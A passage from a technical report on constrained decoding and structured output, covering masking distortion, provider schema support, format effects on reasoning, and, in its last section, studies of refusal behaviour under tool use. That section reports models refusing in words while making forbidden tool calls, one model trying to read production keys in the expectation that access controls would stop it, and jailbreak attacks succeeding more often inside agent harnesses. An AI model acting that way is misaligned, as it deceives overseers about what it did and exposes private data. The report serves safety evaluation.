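The table compares these results with two alternatives. The first rejects invalid output and tries again from the same prompt, up to three attempts in total. The second samples from the model's own distribution over valid strings, keeping only "Ax" and "By" in their original proportions.

| Method | Correct | Valid but wrong | Rejected |
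|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, one attempt | 27% | 5% | 68% |
| No mask, up to three attempts | 57.8% | 10.7% | 31.4% |
| Masking | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Model's own distribution over valid strings | 84.4% | 15.6% | 0% |

Masking raises accuracy from 27% to 37.5%, as the inequality requires, and removes every error that the schema check could have detected. Of the 68% of outputs that previously failed the check, 10.5 percentage points became correct answers and 57.5 became wrong answers that pass it. A developer who monitored only parsing errors would see the failure rate drop from 68% to zero, while the share of wrong records reaching the program rose from 5% to 62.5%.

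Greedy decoding makes the example worse. The most likely first token is A, and the mask then forces x, so the output is "Ax" every time. Without the mask, the model would also start with A, but it would then produce something invalid if any other token were more likely than x. In that case, masking would replace an obvious failure with a silent one on every run.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) calls such a case a trap. In its example, a model gives most of its probability to "great" and "huge", which the grammar forbids. Among the allowed words, "real" is slightly more likely than the rest, and choosing it leads the model to write "real disaster" when the right answer was "major success".

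The distortion in the worked example is larger than usual because the model breaks the format two times out of three. If a model gives 99.9% of its probability to allowed tokens at each of 50 steps, the product of the Zₜ is 0.951, and masking makes the string only about 5% more likely. The distortion is largest for weak models, unusual formats and inputs that don't fit the schema.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

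Grammar-aligned decoding aims for the last row of the table. It tries to sample valid strings in the proportions that the model itself gives them:

p(s | valid) = p(s) / P(valid),

where P(valid) is the total probability of all valid strings, 0.32 in the example. This formula divides every string's probability by the same number, so "By" remains 5.4 times as likely as "Ax". Masking divides "By" by 0.72 and "Ax" by only 0.08. The less willing the model was to finish a string in the required way, the more masking increases that string's probability.

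Özgü and colleagues show the same effect with strings of five binary digits. Their grammar allows 00000 and all sixteen strings that start with 1, and the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position, so each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and the grammar then allows only zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2. The other sixteen strings each have a probability of 1/32, the same as without a mask.

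To correct this, the software would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then complete a valid string. In the worked example, that chance is 0.1 after A, 0.9 after B and zero after C. Multiplying gives 0.05 for A and 0.27 for B, which are in the right proportion. For a real model, calculating the chance exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all the ways the text could continue, and there are far too many.

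Retrying without a mask avoids the calculation. Each output that passes the check is a fair sample from the model's valid outputs, so with enough attempts the results match the last row of the table. The example would need 3.1 attempts on average. A format the model almost never follows could need thousands, and a system that limits the attempts will sometimes have no valid output to return.

*TreeCoder* (2025) describes three ways to approximate the right proportions:

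- ASAp samples repeatedly under the grammar and adjusts the token probabilities as it learns which choices lead to dead ends.
- Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a group of partial outputs and regularly resamples from them.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a complete output and keeps revising it.

All of these methods need extra computation for each request. Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp was up to 20 times slower than plain masking. Their own method, SHIM, does the extra computation once for each grammar. It samples 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model, records which are valid, and trains a small predictor to estimate the chance of validity from the state of the parser and lexer. Compared with plain masking, SHIM takes at most 1.25 times as long, and its outputs were on average four to five times closer to the model's own distribution over valid outputs, by a standard measure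 of distance. The tests covered database queries and a formal language for binary arithmetic, so the gain for ordinary JSON may differ.

Staying closer to the model's distribution helps only if the model tends to give the right answer more probability than the other valid ones. If "Ax" had been correct in the worked example, masking would have been correct 62.5% of the time and grammar-aligned decoding 15.6%. Tuccio and colleagues instead train the model to do well under the mask, which raised scores on their three tasks by an average of 9.8 points. A better decoder may also bring only modest gains in practice, since *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes most of formatting's accuracy loss to the prompt.

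### What providers guarantee

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer output that follows a developer's schema, but each supports only part of the JSON Schema standard. Their documentation from August to October 2026 lists these differences:

| Rule in the schema | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest number | Yes, except for fine-tuned models | No | Yes |
| Shortest and longest list | Yes, except for fine-tuned models | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Yes |
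| Optional fields | No, but a field can be null | Up to 24 per request | Yes |

A numerical limit is awkward to express in an automaton, which matches digits without computing their value. A limit of 480 minutes has to become a rule that accepts any number of one or two digits, a three-digit number starting with 1, 2 or 3, a number from 400 to 479, or 480 itself. Optional fields make the grammar larger. Anthropic estimates that each one roughly doubles part of it, and caps their number to keep compilation short. Anthropic also rejects recursive schemas like the comment thread, but OpenAI accepts them.

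Developers can easily assume a limit is enforced when it isn't. If a schema limits a duration to 480 minutes, most of Anthropic's helper libraries remove the limit before sending the schema and mention it in the field's description instead, which the model may not follow. Many of the helpers then check the response against the original schema. One of the TypeScript helpers skips this check, so a duration of 3,000 minutes would reach the program.

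Anthropic also documents an exception that causes no error. When a schema limits a field to a fixed list of values, the model may return one with different capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" instead of "Conversation topic 3". A program that looks for an exact match would not recognize it.

Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* states that in strict mode, a tool call always names a tool that the developer provided, and its arguments always fit that tool's schema. This rules out the malformed calls described in the previous sections, but the model can still choose the wrong tool or make no call when it should. Anthropic allows strict mode for at most 20 tools in a request and advises developers with many tools to reserve it for those where a violation would cause real problems. Large agents will therefore probably run some tools without it.

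No provider guarantees that the values are correct. Google's guide to structured outputs in Gemini tells developers to validate values and to plan for output that fits the schema but is wrong. OpenAI's current guide warns that the schema can itself lead the model to make up values when the input is unrelated to the fields, because the model always tries to fill them in.

If the prompt has no email address for Dana, for example, the model can no longer leave out the attendee, because the mask prevents it from closing the object until it has written something in that format. A developer can allow the field to be null, and OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values when the input doesn't fit the task. Both approaches depend on the model recognizing that the information is missing.

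The guarantee does not cover refusals or truncation. Output can be truncated because the mask ensures only that a valid ending exists, not that it fits within the token limit.

Asadulaev's engine closes this gap. For every state, it calculates the fewest tokens needed to finish, and it blocks any token that would leave too few. Under tight token limits, all 90 test outputs were valid, compared with 3 of 90 without the rule. But a model that is still writing as it nears the limit must now end its text early, so a meeting description might break off halfway even though the JSON is valid.

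## Whether format requirements weaken reasoning

A schema guarantee covers only the form of an answer, and having to write in that form may make the answer itself worse. Researchers have argued over this since 2024, when Tam and colleagues published *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which tested a range of models on problems they had to solve in JSON, XML or YAML. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), the models reasoned much worse in these formats than in free text, and stricter formats lowered performance more. The company dottxt, which maintains the Outlines library for structured output and so had a stake in the result, replied that the paper had compared constrained and unconstrained runs unfairly. Later experiments support part of its complaint.

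Lee and colleagues define the format tax as a model's accuracy in free text minus its accuracy in a required format. This loss could arise in two ways. Asking for JSON in the prompt may change how the model approaches the problem, and enforcing JSON in the decoder blocks tokens the model might have used. Five studies from 2026 disagree about which of these lowers accuracy more, and about whether good models lose any accuracy at all.

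### How much accuracy models lose

To separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, Lee and colleagues ran each model in free text, with a prompt that asked for a format, and with the same prompt plus an enforced grammar. They used 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles, with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as the formats. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models. For the main comparison, they switched off thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the visible answer.

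The open models averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Asking for a format therefore lowered the average by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered the average by another 1.6. Format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the effect was already present with the prompt alone.

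Three of the commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, gained between 1 and 3 points on average when the prompt specified a format. Grok and GPT-5.4-nano gained the most, largely on the logic puzzles, where the required fields seem to have made them work through the clues more carefully. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points.

GPT-5.4-nano did have one severe failure. Its score on the mathematics problems fell from 88.9% to 29.5% when the decoder enforced XML, and the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON did not cause a similar drop. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model to work under JSON constraints and that the training did not carry over to other formats.

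Asking a model for JSON may make its answers less accurate by changing how much it writes. In the open models, 71% of the structured answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions, and the median answer was 162 tokens shorter. Models most often went from right to wrong on questions where the answer's length changed a lot in either direction. Some of these switches from right to wrong are due to chance, since the researchers sampled each answer only once, at a setting that allows random variation.

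Format matters much less on easy problems. Fan tested four models and found no significant change in their performance on grade-school arithmetic. Fan also cites a study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### Long schemas and low token limits

Fan found a large drop on harder problems. On 100 of the hardest problems in a competition mathematics collection, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% in free text but 52.5% in JSON, although its score did not fall in the study by Lee and colleagues.

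The two studies asked for very different JSON. Lee and colleagues used a schema with two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's schema took 1,774 characters to describe. It made the model restate the problem, list every known value with its unit and role, name likely pitfalls, check each step, and suggest another method before giving the answer. Fan also limited responses to 2,048 tokens, a quarter of the limit in the other study. Raising the limit removed most of the loss:

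| Study | Schema | Token limit | Responses cut off | Accuracy in JSON | Change from free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | Long | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% | −36.2 |
| Fan | Long | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% | −7.0 |
| Fan | Long | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% | −4.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Two fields | 8,192 | Not reported | 92.9% | +1.1 |

With the lowest limit, 49 of 100 responses ran out of tokens, and 45 of those were wrong. When Fan's scoring program finds no final answer, it takes the last number in the text, so a solution that broke off halfway was usually counted as wrong. With a two-field schema much like the one Lee and colleagues used, Haiku scored 90.3% in Fan's tests, compared with 86.0% for free text in the same batch of runs. The two studies' results for Haiku therefore agree when the schema and token limit are similar.

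Truncation does not explain every loss. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with the long schema although none of its responses hit the output limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score by only 2 points. When Fan gave the same model a prompt that asked for all the same steps in ordinary prose, it scored 53.7%. The extra instructions therefore lowered the score by about 9 points, and requiring JSON lowered it by about 19 more. Fan's explanation is that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks leaves the model less capacity for the mathematics. The results fit that explanation, but researchers cannot inspect a closed model's internals to confirm it.

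Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune, with 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON. But when Fan later repeated the long-schema runs, Sonnet scored only 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's serving software and keeps the earlier figures. A change that affects only the long schema is still a risk for anyone who uses one, so Sonnet's immunity is less certain than the main result suggests.

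Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in any of these studies, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% under a format requirement on 133 problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and by 4 points on graduate-level science questions. Either drop alone could be due to chance. The loss is statistically significant when the two sets of results are pooled, but Fan chose that analysis after seeing the results. With thinking mode on, Opus scored 94.7% on the contest problems in JSON.

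### Forced function calling

Many services let a developer require the model to call a particular function. The model then usually writes the arguments straight away, without any text before them. Fan tested GPT-4o-mini on the hard mathematics problems in four ways:

| How the model had to answer | Accuracy | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON, through the service's JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
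| The long schema, requested in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| A forced function call | 10% | 328 |

When the function was available but optional, GPT-4o-mini did not call it 92 times out of 100 and scored 57%. GPT-4o, a larger model, wrote out its reasoning and called the function in the same response 70 times out of 100. It also scored 57%, about the same as in free text.

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can carry out a long calculation only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that a model limited to a finite set of answers, with no reasoning before them, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Fan saw the effect in practice with GPT-4o, whose score fell from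 56.3% to 17.0% when the schema allowed only a number, and rose to 58.7% when the schema also had a field for reasoning.

Suppose a user asks the calendar assistant for a meeting three working days before the end of the month. A model that can write out its reasoning first can count back past the weekend, but if the developer forces a call to `create_event`, the model has to give the date without any working. A wrong date would still pass the schema check. Fan's 10% figure comes from one older model on very hard problems, so the effect on most real tool calls will be far smaller.

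### Whether the prompt or the decoder is to blame

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, attributes the loss of accuracy to the decoder, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues conclude. Verma tested three open models on 200 grade-school arithmetic problems, with five runs each. The effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 3.4-point loss in accuracy to a 5.7-point gain. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

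That conclusion depends heavily on Llama, which Lee and colleagues did not test. Verma does not print the enforced schema, so it is hard to tell why Llama's score dropped. The schema probably left some room for intermediate steps, since Qwen3-8B scored 93.9% with it. A closely related model, Llama3-8B, did much better on similar problems in *Constrained Decoding*, the October paper by Nguyen and colleagues. It scored 71.8% in enforced JSON and 77.8% when it could reason before the JSON began.

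Qwen3-8B appears in three of the studies, and its scores point to a different verdict in each:

| Study | Problems | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 84.0% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| Verma | Grade-school arithmetic | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Grade-school arithmetic | 88.8% | 56.7% | 90.9% |

The first two rows differ mainly in how hard the problems were. In the last row, the score for requested JSON is low because Nguyen and colleagues mark an answer wrong if it does not parse, even when the only fault is a code fence around correct JSON. Only 62.6% of Qwen3-8B's responses parsed without enforcement, but about nine in ten of those were right, and its accuracy with enforcement was also about nine in ten. Gemma2-9B almost never produced JSON that parsed without enforcement, so enforcement raised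 its score from 0% to 86.7%.

Lee and colleagues give credit for a correct answer in any form, which measures how well the model reasons. The stricter method measures how often a program receives a correct answer it can read. The choice of method can reverse a result, as *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) shows for very small models on two-step arithmetic. With the format enforced, the share of responses containing the right answer fell from 32.2% to 5.3%, but the share with the right answer in valid JSON rose from 3.3% to 5.3%.

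The scoring also explains why enforcement can lower accuracy even though masking never makes a valid string less likely. If correct answers outside the format count, blocking them can lower the score, as it did for the open models in Lee and colleagues' study. Enforcement lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, but some drops were larger. On competition mathematics in JSON, Qwen3-8B dropped 6.5 points and the small SmolLM3-3B about 11.

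When Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the expected format the same, enforcing the format either left accuracy unchanged or raised it. In a test that involved joining the last letters of four names, Qwen3-8B already followed the format and scored 75.6% both with and without enforcement. Larger gains, of up to 17.4 points, came when the constraint also specified that the answer must have exactly four letters. One model correctly worked out the letters o, y, a and a, but wrote "oya" without this constraint and "oyaa" with it.

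Nguyen and colleagues' proof does not apply to a mask that also constrains a reasoning field inside the JSON. Such a mask may block good lines of reasoning along with bad ones, and they accept that it could either help or hurt. Their experiments also found a large gap between reasoning in JSON and in free text, which they, like Lee and colleagues, attribute to the prompt.

Output can get much worse when the prompt doesn't ask for the format the decoder enforces. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, reported 48.9% for Llama3-8B in enforced JSON on grade-school arithmetic, 23 points below the October figure. The earlier prompts apparently asked for a plain-text answer while the decoder enforced JSON. Lee and colleagues excluded runs in which the prompt never mentioned the enforced format, because the output was incoherent.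 dottxt had a point here, since mismatched prompts can make constrained decoding look much worse than it is.

### Small models and the calendar result

Ray's study tested three models small enough to run on a phone or a laptop, with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,000 short problems. Enforcing the schema raised the share of responses that fitted it from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that both fitted the schema and were wrong also rose, from 49.5% to 88.9%.

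Nearly all the responses that enforcement made valid were wrong, but about four in five of the invalid responses had already been wrong without it. The enforced schema allowed only the answer, which probably explains much of the drop in arithmetic accuracy. The effect also varied between models. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate with enforcement because it had done so badly without it.

Ray's most striking result comes from calendar calls much like those in this report's running example. Qwen2.5-1.5B received 200 requests that stated the date, time, duration, attendee and topic. It got 91.5% of the calls right when only the prompt asked for JSON, but 48.0% when the schema was enforced. In one case the user asked for 30 minutes with Leo and the model booked 180. All 400 calls across both conditions fitted the schema, so parsers and schema checks would have caught none of the errors.

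This result conflicts with the rule about masking. Let p(A) and q(A) be the probabilities that the model writes one of a set A of valid strings without and with a mask, and let ε be the probability of an invalid string without a mask. Since no valid string becomes less likely, those in A can gain only the probability that the mask takes from invalid strings:

p(A) ≤ q(A) ≤ p(A) + ε

Let A be the calls that are valid but wrong, which made up 8.5% of all calls without a mask. None of the 200 unmasked calls was invalid, so ε is very unlikely to be above 1.5%. If only the mask had changed, wrong calls should have stayed at or below about 10%. They reached 52% with the mask, which is far too large a difference to be chance. Something else must also have changed between the two sets of runs, or the mask must have blocked strings that the schema allows.

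Ray does not report which condition failed, but there are several candidates:

- **The prompt.** The one prompt that Ray prints does not name argument fields such as `duration_minutes`, yet every call made without enforcement used the right names. The model must have seen them somewhere, so at least one set of runs probably had instructions that Ray does not print.
- **The order of the fields.** A schema check accepts the fields in any order, but many decoding engines require the order in the schema. If the model would have chosen another order, the mask blocked calls that the check would have accepted.
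- **A fault in the engine.** All 104 wrong calls had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. The duration is the only number in the call and the only field with a minimum value, so the engine may have handled that rule badly.

Ray does not give the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, for either set of runs. A different temperature could also have changed the results.

The same conflict appears in another of Ray's tasks, where a model has to track objects as people swap them. Without enforcement, 98.7% of responses were valid and 29.0% were correct. With enforcement, 16.5% were correct, although the rule implies that at least 29.0% should have been.

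Verma's tests of tool calls were consistent with the rule. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time on part of a standard benchmark, and enforcing the schema did not change the share of correct calls. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and the share of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%.

Ray's calendar figures are therefore weak evidence that masking itself harms reasoning. They still matter to a developer, who has to use the whole system, including its prompts and any faults in its engine. Turning on schema enforcement in this system more than quintupled the number of wrong meetings and caused no error messages.

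### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If the trouble comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, a model should do better when it finishes reasoning before it starts on the format. Researchers have tried several ways to arrange this:

- **Two passes.** The model answers in free text, and a second call turns the answer into JSON.
- **Thinking mode.** The model reasons in a separate block, and the format applies only to what follows.
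- **CRANE.** Banerjee and colleagues have the model switch between free text and constrained text, using special quotation marks to show where each constrained part begins and ends.
- **In-Writing.** The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token. The decoder then enforces the schema for the rest of the response.

Lee and colleagues tested the first two on their open models. Two passes significantly improved accuracy over reasoning and formatting together in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in 2. Thinking mode improved 43 and worsened 11, with a larger average gain (9.2 points, compared with 6.8 for two passes). In a separate test, five models wrote worse prose when asked for LaTeX, as judged by another model. The losses ranged from 4 to 16 points even after the researchers removed the markup. Thinking mode did not help, but two passes recovered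 part of the loss for most models.

CRANE and In-Writing need only one call. In the In-Writing paper, Nguyen and colleagues criticize CRANE, a rival to their own method, for needing complicated prompts and usually handling just one field. Only the prompt makes the model put its final answer inside the special marks, so a program may not find the answer.

In-Writing has to detect when the reasoning ends. One version starts enforcing the schema when the model writes an opening brace, but a brace can also appear mid-calculation, and the decoder would then cut the reasoning short. Another version starts the JSON when the model produces the token that normally ends a response. In one example, a model works out that Bob's last dance partner is Helga, then fills in the JSON with "A", the letter of that option, because the schema requires a letter.

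Nguyen and colleagues' October paper compares these approaches on the task of joining the last letters of four names:

| Model | Reasoning inside enforced JSON | In-Writing | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.0% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9% | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Reasoning before writing the JSON made a very large difference to the two weakest models but only a few points' difference to the newest. Qwen3-8B did slightly better when it reasoned inside the JSON. In-Writing added fewer than 15 tokens to a response, while using two passes roughly doubles the token count.

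Ray found a similar pattern with four small models, each tested on 100 problems. The models got 26.8% right when the schema allowed only an answer, 36.5% when it also had a field for a short explanation, and 40.7% when they solved the problem before putting the answer into JSON. Ray also lists a "delayed" version of the calendar test with 91.5% correct, but a program produced it by rewriting the calls the model had made without enforcement, so it doesn't test the effect of reasoning first.

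Fan's evidence is harder to interpret because one prompt changed two things at once. Haiku rose from 54.3% to 82.0% when the prompt told it to solve the problem in ordinary language and then write the JSON, but that JSON was also much shorter than the long schema. Haiku had scored 90.3% with the two-field schema while reasoning inside the JSON, so the shorter schema may have helped more than the change in order. GPT-4o-mini also scored slightly higher with the two-field schema (58.3%) than when it formatted last (56.7%). For many applications, a short schema with a reasoning field before the answer may be enough.

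### Which models still lose accuracy

Format requirements now weaken reasoning only slightly, if at all, in recent commercial models that have a short schema, enough tokens and room to reason. In-Writing lets open models reason before they write the formatted answer, much as Anthropic's enforced mode already does.

Format requirements can still weaken reasoning in several common situations. Some developers turn thinking mode off to save time or money, and Lee and colleagues measured losses under that condition in open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Others force a function call before the model has had a chance to reason, or combine a long schema with a low token limit. Older, cheaper models such as GPT-4o-mini lose accuracy even with ample tokens. None of the five studies tested open models much larger than 32 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying their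 results to function calling, where the schema can rule out wrong actions as well as wrong formats.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, SmolLM3-3B produced valid output only 36% of the time without enforcement, compared with 76% for Qwen3-32B. A developer who puts a model this small on a phone can hardly do without enforcement, but the smallest models are also the most likely to give wrong answers in a valid format.

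## Whether output format changes refusals and other safety behaviour

A required output format could also affect whether a model declines a harmful request. Models learn to refuse mostly in ordinary sentences, which a program expecting JSON or a tool call may not accept. A model that refuses in chat might still make a harmful tool call. A schema might leave the model no way to decline or to ask for missing information. A format might also trigger bad behaviour that never appears in ordinary conversation. Each of these three possibilities needs its own evidence, because most experiments on refusals and tool calls changed much more than the format.

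### Refusing in words while making the call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for runs in which a model refuses in words but makes a forbidden tool call anyway. In one, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while calling functions to query clinical data and export a document.

The study gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. The harmful requests asked for sensitive data, and most used known tricks for getting past a model's safety training. Each request was tested separately with three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the model to check for authorization and decline improper requests, and one encouraged tool use. The study collected 17,420 usable data points, including repeats and legitimate requests for comparison.

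A run counts as a gap if the model attempted a forbidden call, but its final message contains a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools. Even with the safety prompt, 219 runs met this definition, about 5% of the roughly 4,500 harmful requests that ran with that prompt. All six models contributed some of them:

| Model | Forbidden call, neutral prompt | Forbidden call, safety prompt | Refusal with forbidden call, neutral prompt | Refusal with forbidden call, safety prompt |
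|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 7% | 4% |

In most of the unsafe runs, the model did not refuse. With the safety prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 attempted a forbidden call in 62% of runs but also refused in only 7%. Refusals that come with a forbidden call matter most to people who treat a refusal as a sign that nothing happened. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused 266 times, and 211 of those refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call. For Claude, the share was 7%.

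Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of its lead to avoiding tools, noting that all six models did about equally badly in runs with at least one call. But making no call is also the right response to a request for forbidden data. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so looking only at runs with calls excludes most of the runs in which a model behaved well.

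The refusal that counts is in the final message, after the tools have returned their data, so a model could query the records, notice that they are private, and then decline to pass them on. Of the 219 runs, 167 contained exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira think exploration is an unlikely explanation, since the model made one forbidden call and stopped. But a model would also be likely to make one call and then refuse if the returned data had alerted it. Reading a patient's file without permission is still a violation, but a less serious one than repeating its contents to the user, which happened in 1% to 33% of runs with the safety prompt, depending on the model.

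*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In each test, the model received a tool for fetching web pages, a web address, and one of 296 harmful requests that the page could help with. Across all models, 33.6% of the tool calls came with a written refusal. The rate ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. These refusals came in the same turn as the call, probably before the model had read anything the tool returned, so a reversal after the call is a less likely explanation here.

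Fetching a page does little harm in itself, so Nawal and colleagues also judged the answers that followed. On average, 74.5% of the answers after a tool call were harmful. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67%, mostly from what it had learned in training. A safety test that counted only tool calls would have ranked it the safest of the seven models.

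### Requests refused in chat and repeated with tools

Neither of these studies measured how often a model would have refused the same requests in chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, did. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools. They then took the requests that a model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe call when it had tools:

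| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those with an unsafe call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command-R-7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made more than twice as many unsafe calls on the requests it had refused. A chat-based safety test would have scored the two models about the same. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt lowered the rate of unsafe calls for every model, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

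Command-R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but this figure needs careful interpretation. Every one of those calls was unsafe. The model also called tools less often for harmless requests, 40% of the time compared with 83% for Llama.

A program checked each call against 20 rules, some of which mark a call as unsafe if a required approval field is missing or empty, so some of the unsafe calls may also have been schema violations. Enforcing the schema would have made the model put something in the approval field, and the rules might have accepted an invented ticket number as safe.

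### Why a refusal may not carry over

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models generate text and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the text. In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message but put the real social security number in a tool call's arguments. The two processes can't be entirely separate, though, because the safety prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six models. For GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 69% to 27%.

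One of Claude's transcripts suggests another explanation, which is that the model recognizes the danger but relies on the harness to deal with it. Claude identified the request as an attempt to get around its safety guidelines and decided not to comply. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. The tools did block it in that run. An automated classifier found similar reasoning in 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs, but the count is approximate because the classifier matched keywords.

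Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside their five models. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and earlier research by Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat largely depends on a single direction among those numbers. Researchers can measure the strength of this refusal signal and turn it up or down. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when the model had tools than when it was answering in chat. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe tool call. When one safe run and one unsafe run were picked at random, the unsafe run had the weaker signal between 76% and 86% of the time.

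They then restored the signal to its level in chat. This prevented 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command-R. It prevented 90% in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of these cases the model made no call. When a model with the restored signal did call a tool, the call was still unsafe 80% to 96% of the time. The signal thus seems to influence whether the model calls a tool, but to have little effect on whether the call is safe.

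Turning the signal up further was impractical because, in Mistral and Llama, a setting strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of calls for harmless requests. The researchers also may not have found the right signal in every model, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat.

Nawal and colleagues tested more directly whether refusals learned in text can carry over to tool calls. They fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. None of these examples contained a tool call. On new harmful requests, the rate of tool calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. These three models still called the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

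The results for the other four models are unclear. Llama-3.2-3B also used the tool less often for harmless requests, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using it for harmless requests altogether, and Qwen2.5-7B began repeating the tokens that start a tool call. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once with a single recipe, so another recipe might have worked better. Still, the three successes show that text refusals and tool calls can share something that training changes, even if this doesn't happen reliably.

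### The same model inside a scientific agent

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, compared four GPT models on their own with the same models inside five harnesses built for chemistry and biology. They used 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more harmful, and tried each one three times. A request counted as a failure if any of the three responses gave harmful help. The table shows how much each harness changed the failure rate, in percentage points, when the researchers asked directly, without any trick:

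| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, so the small changes may be due to chance, but the large ones are not. GPT-5.2, for example, failed on 2% of requests on its own and 72% inside DrugAgent. GPT-6 Luna, the newest model in the study, did no worse in any harness when asked directly.

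GPT-6 Luna did worse under an automated attack that keeps rewording a request in response to the model's answers. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 8% to 30% inside the harnesses. For GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. For GPT-5.2, the rate was 56% without a harness; one harness lowered it by 20 points and two raised it by 20. The researchers ran this attack only once because of its cost, and they do not know which part of a harness caused the changes.

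### What the tool studies cannot separate

These four studies are good evidence that a developer should test an agent's actions as well as its words. They are weak evidence about output format, because none of them compares runs with and without schema enforcement, and each leaves other explanations open:

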